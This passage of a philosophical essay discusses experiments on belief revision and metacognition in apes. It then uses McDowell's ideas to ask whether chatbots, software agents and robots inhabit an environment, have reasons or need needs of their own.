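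In the second study, 17 apes watched food go into one of two boxes. The experimenter secretly arranged for a partner to see food in the other box and choose that one. Children of both ages checked more often after such a disagreement, but the apes ignored it. The apes had been paying attention, because they followed the partner's choice 63 per cent of the time when they had no information of their own.

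*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a newer experiment in which 22 chimpanzees saw a competitor choose the opposite box. They changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The result is only just significant, but it is compatible with the earlier one, because the apes that ignored their partners in that experiment had seen where the food went and so had good evidence of their own.

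Subias and colleagues review many studies of apes and monkeys that seem to know when they don't know something. In the best-known task, an experimenter puts food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view and sometimes behind a screen. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans bend down to look into the tubes more often when they haven't seen where the food went. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* considers a simpler account, on which an ape goes for food if it has seen where the food is and otherwise searches until it sees it. But Subias and colleagues point out that apes look less when they have heard the food rattle. When looking takes more effort, apes also cut down mainly on the looks they don't need.

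Rhesus monkeys can decline a memory test, and they tend to do so when they can't remember the answer. In some studies, they must decide before they see the test, so they can't be reacting to difficulty in choosing between the answers. Peter Carruthers and others have suggested that such animals may simply feel anxious or curious and act on the feeling. Josef Perner distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A monkey may decline the test because it is uncertain, without thinking about its uncertainty.

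McDowell's defender should concede that these studies show some animals do not simply act on their first inclination. But an ape that looks again may just want another look, without considering whether what it has already seen is a good reason to choose one box.

### What an experiment could settle

The experimenters mostly see their results as narrowing the gap between apes and people. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that rationality "in its fundamental form is not uniquely human". In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, her colleague Jan Engelmann said that the chimpanzees' behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the research, agreed but thought it unclear how an animal could represent a belief without language. Schleihauf also suggests that people are special because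 "we give and ask for reasons", which is fairly close to McDowell's view.

Philosophers disagree partly about words. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, notes that whether animals think depends on what counts as thinking, and lists McDowell among those who hold that genuine rational thinking involves being able to evaluate and correct one's thoughts. The philosopher Hofmann defends the less demanding view that a subject can respond to reasons without having the concept of a reason. No experiment could show which of them uses "rational" correctly. McDowell similarly treats denying concepts to animals as a choice of terminology.

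An experiment could test whether an ape stops relying on a clue when it learns that the clue is misleading, in a situation so new that earlier disappointments could not explain its behaviour. If it did so with many kinds of clue, an explanation in terms of particular objects and noises would be less plausible. These results would support the view that apes evaluate evidence, though a determined sceptic could still look for a simpler explanation.

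It would also challenge McDowell's claim that only language makes it possible to step back from an inclination and assess one's reasons. If he means that assessing a reason is partly a matter of being able to put it into words, then apes fail by definition and the experiments are irrelevant. But if he means that language happens to be what gives people this ability, an ape that had the ability without language would prove him wrong. His claim needs something like the second reading to tell us anything about apes beyond the fact that they don't talk.

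Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, ask how children come to reflect on reasons. They ascribe to McDowell and others the view that animals and very young children are rational only in a loose or metaphorical sense. This overstates the view in McDowell's 2018 paper, but he still needs to explain how children develop the ability to reflect on reasons. Melis and Blakey propose that children first learn from repeated disappointments that a source is unreliable, and that the ability to think about reasons grows out of this. Two-year-olds showed no sign of this ability in Blakey's experiment with the two screens. Engelmann and his colleagues are now repeating the chimpanzee experiments with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and children, including toddlers, who can say very little about their reasons.

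## Whether artificial agents inhabit an environment

McDowell comments on artificial intelligence in *The Content of Perceptual Experience*, which Noë and Thompson reprint. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly accused a colleague of believing that our intelligence is artificial intelligence. McDowell calls this belief ridiculous but almost correct. He thinks people are really intelligent but have artificial intelligence inside them. This is because the brain understands nothing, even though scientists find it useful to describe it as if it did. By "artificial" he means imitation, not made by someone.

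For McDowell, the brain's intelligence is like artificial flowers, which only imitate flowers. He does not discuss whether a machine that people built could have real intelligence of its own, just as artificial light is real light that people produce.

McDowell's comparison of a brain in a vat with a calculator does not settle this either. Both are syntactic engines, but so is a frog's brain, and McDowell thinks the frog is informed of things. If a machine could not be informed of anything because its circuits understand nothing, the same would be true of frogs and people. So his argument leaves open whether a machine could be related to its circuits as a frog is to its brain. It also implies that even if the circuits resembled a brain, that would not be enough to show that the machine has a mind.

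In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) answer critics who call language models "just autocomplete" by pointing out that a van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil but is not only that. McDowell could agree that describing a mechanism does not settle what the whole can do, but for him the whole must be something that lives in an environment. So we need to ask what an artificial agent's environment is, what counts as doing well there, and whose needs set that standard. We can then apply McDowell's two controls by asking what a creature would need to be informed of to do equally well, and whether the agent's equipment could inform it of that. Applying the controls to machines is a reconstruction, because McDowell applied them only to frogs and the philosophers who debate artificial intelligence mostly respond to each other.

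### A model that only answers in text

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The best models of 2026 can answer difficult questions in almost any field and solve research problems in mathematics.

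Suppose a language model has no camera or tools, and only receives and produces text. Its environment, if it has one, is the conversation. It does well if its answers are true and helpful, but only its users need them. A wrong answer about when a train leaves may make a traveller miss it, but does not harm the model.

A creature would presumably need to be informed about coconuts to answer questions about them as well as the model does. It is less clear that the model's equipment could inform it of anything except text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a clever octopus taps the cable between two islands and learns which signals usually follow which. The octopus then cuts the cable and sends one islander the sort of replies the other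 would have sent. Bender and Koller think the octopus still doesn't know what "coconut" means, because it has no way to connect the word with coconuts.

Researchers have found that the inner states of language models match the world in some ways. Williams describes a study in which activity inside a model varied with the dates of events mentioned in a prompt, so the order of the inner states matched the order of the events. But because almost any two structures correspond somehow, Williams argues that a correspondence can give a state content about the world only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at a task. Williams thinks text-only models may meet this condition.

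Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for an inner state to represent something:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can use this information.
- Using it enables the system to behave reliably in ways that concern the thing, even when conditions change a little.
- The state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

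A map of Toronto represents the city for someone who uses it to find her way. It also carries information about the ink the printer had, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing she does with the map concerns ink. Yetman argues that representations in this sense drive some of what language models do, but takes no position on whether the models have beliefs or understand anything. McDowell would probably treat these representations like those of the frog's visual system. They help explain how the model produces its answers, but they do not settle whether anything is informed.

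Cappelen and Dever answer the octopus example by pointing out how much people learn from what others tell them. The two philosophers have never visited the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can think and write about them. They argue that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. In their example, a user tells ChatGPT about a bag of 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT is almost certain that a marble picked at random is red, until the user adds that the picked marble is small.

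The example shows that ChatGPT can revise an answer in light of new information. But McDowell requires thought to answer to experience. Cappelen and Dever have presumably seen other mountains, while a text-only model never has a mountain or a cat in view. Unless receiving text counts as experience, it is hard to see what experience its thoughts could answer to.

### A software agent

Many companies now use language models as agents that work with tools. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug. It opens some files, changes a line and runs the program's tests. One test still fails, so it reads the error message and tries something else. In 2026 such agents can work alone for hours, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

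In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros worried that agents' errors would accumulate over long tasks. They imagined an agent that gets 98 per cent of a cake recipe right but puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Agents still make mistakes, but they now correct enough of them to finish many long tasks.

The agent's environment consists of files, programs and websites. Unlike a text-only chatbot, the agent can change things there and find out what its changes did. A creature that did the agent's job as well as the agent does would need to be informed, for example, that a test had failed, and the agent's equipment seems able to inform it of that. A text-only chatbot receives only descriptions of coconuts, but the agent can take in a file of program code itself, because the file consists of text. The objection that language models never get beyond words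 is therefore much weaker here, because the agent works on words and symbols.

The agent's work also resembles McDowell's examples of action. The agent can be fixing the bug even if someone switches off the computer before the fix is complete. If the programmer asks why it opened a certain file, it can say that it was looking for the faulty function. It can also write a plan for tomorrow, whereas McDowell thinks a cat can't form intentions purely for the future.

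An agent's stated reasons may not be good evidence of why it acted. Millière and Buckner report that the steps a model writes out before answering can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical steps. These findings cast doubt on whether an agent's explanations express its intentions the way a pedestrian's statement "I am crossing the street" does.

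It is also unclear what the agent is. The network alone is comparable to a brain. It doesn't keep a record of a job by itself, so engineers give it notes to read back. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on photographs and written instructions. The whole system of network, notes and tools is a better candidate. But an engineer can copy this system or give its notes to a different network, so it is less clearly a single thing than a frog is.

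According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin thinks a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. To have desires, Butlin thinks, a system must also acquire a coherent set of goals through learning. Most of these systems do not, because their designers specify their goals.

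### A robot

Engineers also use the technology behind language models to control robots. A robot whose environment is a kitchen might receive camera images and the instruction "Put the cup in the sink", and move its arm accordingly. To do this reliably, a creature would need to be informed of the cup's location, and a robot with suitable cameras and computers can detect that location. The robot has a particular cup in front of it, so its situation is closer than the chatbot's to that of someone who judges that *that* cat is asleep.

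A robot is easier to distinguish from its mechanism than a software agent is. A robot is a single body that moves among other things, and its computer controls that body as a brain controls an animal's. But having a body isn't enough to make something an agent, since a washing machine has a body and isn't an agent.

The robot does well if the cup ends up in the sink, but its owner is the one who wants a tidy kitchen. It is doubtful that an empty battery is bad for the robot itself and not just for its owner, even though the robot stops without power and some robots return to a charger by themselves. A robot with an empty battery can stand in a cupboard for a month and then work as well as before, whereas a frog that goes without food for long enough dies.

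### Reasons without an environment

Chatbots, unlike frogs, can discuss reasons. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that an AI system can inhabit the space of reasons if it can give reasons and ask for them. McDowell also uses the phrase "space of reasons", which comes from Sellars. Marchettoni holds that the extreme complexity of neural networks does not prevent systems built on them from being rational agents.

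Chatbots also use language, which McDowell thinks a creature needs to assess its reasons. A chatbot may withdraw a claim when a user points out a gap in its argument, which looks more like responding to reasons as such than anything the chimpanzees did with their boxes. If chatbots do respond to reasons as such, then text-only chatbots have reasons despite having hardly any environment, unlike frogs, which inhabit an environment without having reasons.

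McDowell could not easily accept this description of chatbots, because he thinks of human reason as a form that animal life takes. Brandom explains a claim's meaning by its role in inference, so on his view a chatbot's lack of experience matters much less. Whether one agrees with Marchettoni therefore depends partly on whether Brandom or McDowell is right about human thought.

Jacob Browning, a philosopher at Baruch College, sets a more demanding standard in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*. Drawing on Kant, he says that to know what it is talking about, a speaker must be able to reason logically, have purposes, grasp a world that exists independently of its thoughts, and be a single self that takes responsibility for its claims.

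Browning adopts Haugeland's idea of ersatz intentionality, which resembles real intentionality but is deficient in some way. He thinks many animals have something of this sort. For example, crows can drop pebbles into a tube of water to bring food within reach, but only some can apply the trick to a new problem. McDowell's standard for being informed of things is lower, since frogs meet it, so a machine could fail Browning's test and still be informed of things as a frog is.

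Browning also argues that language models don't understand how physical things behave. In his favourite example, from a 2022 paper, a model was asked how to get a couch onto a roof without using the stairs or a pulley, and it suggested inflating the couch. Models have improved a lot since then, so old mistakes are weak evidence about the models of 2026. His condition about the self is harder to meet by improving a model's answers, because it concerns whether anyone takes responsibility for them.

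### Whether an agent must have needs of its own

McDowell writes that we describe an animal's brain as if it directed behaviour to suit the facts, given the animal's "needs or goals". He doesn't say whether goals would be enough for an agent that had no needs. Philosophers who write about artificial agents disagree about this.

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that an agent must maintain itself as a distinct thing, have standards of success that arise from this self-maintenance, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. Their main example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium constantly rebuilds itself, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it. Language models fail the first two conditions, because people maintain them and set their training targets. They partly meet the third when they work with tools and notes.

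The best reason to require that an agent have needs of its own is that standards set by others are too easy to meet. A thermostat meets its owner's standard if it keeps the room at 20 degrees, but few people think it is informed of the temperature. If doing well at someone else's task were enough, thermostats and calculators would also inhabit environments. Requiring needs excludes them, and it also explains why an animal's life should matter, which McDowell appeals to but says little to explain.

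Oddly, this requirement counts the bacterium as an agent but excludes a robot that can tidy a kitchen. Barandiaran and Almendros also cite language models' failure to detect their own mistakes unprompted as a sign that the models have no standards of their own. But they acknowledge that developers now often build self-evaluation into models, so they would have to say that a model that checks its work is only applying its trainers' standards.

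Barandiaran and Almendros think an agent's standards can come from its habits, not only from its metabolism. They think a person's habits can sustain one another and form an identity with its own standards. One of them, for example, struggles to write well because he thinks of himself as a philosopher. A software agent that kept its own notes for years might also develop such habits, but they would have to depend on what it did and not just on what its engineers told it to do.

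Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite view with what they call the Hog Argument:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, as anyone can observe.
2. Something that does this normally also has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.
3. So, unless there is strong evidence against it, we should conclude that ChatGPT has them too.

Some writers respond to the objection that ChatGPT lacks something a mind needs by asking whether minds need it and whether ChatGPT lacks it. They point out, for instance, that a person who could never feel hunger would still be a person. They also think things can go better or worse for ChatGPT, because it has goals that people can frustrate. On their view, ChatGPT wants to answer questions, and someone could thwart this by training it on false information.

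Their best argument on this point is that a goal is no less real because training produced it. People get many of their goals from evolution, parents and teachers. A guide dog learns to cross roads by a standard its trainer sets, and nobody doubts that it sees the traffic. But the guide dog also gets hungry and tired, so the example doesn't show that a creature could be informed of things if all its goals came from others and it had no needs.

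The first step of the Hog Argument relies on people's ability to recognise minds. Cappelen and Dever think this ability is excellent, since we almost never mistake a tree for something that talks to us, and ELIZA, an early chatbot, fooled people only briefly, if at all. But until recently nearly everything that could hold a conversation was also alive, so our past success doesn't show that we can recognise a mind in something that talks without being alive. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Browning recalls a 1940s experiment in which viewers described moving circles and triangles as trying to block each other.

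The public may also attribute more to artificial agents than most experts would accept. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. They also report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious.

Cappelen and Dever also discuss the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a simple question-answering system based on a language model does not inhabit the world that human speakers share. They reply that there is only one world, and that it contains language models as well as chickens and paperclips. They admit that this is an uncharitable reading of Shanahan. Their reply would not be adequate against McDowell either, because by "inhabiting" an environment he means living in it, which can be done well or badly, and not just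 being located in it, as a paperclip is in an office.

A robot that found its own power and replaced its worn parts would be a useful test case. Barandiaran and Almendros would have some reason to call it an agent, because it would depend on its own activity to keep going. Cappelen and Dever could say that repairing itself would not improve its understanding of cups. The phrase "needs or goals" fits either view, but McDowell's treatment of the frog is closer to Barandiaran and Almendros's, since it starts partly from what frogs need.
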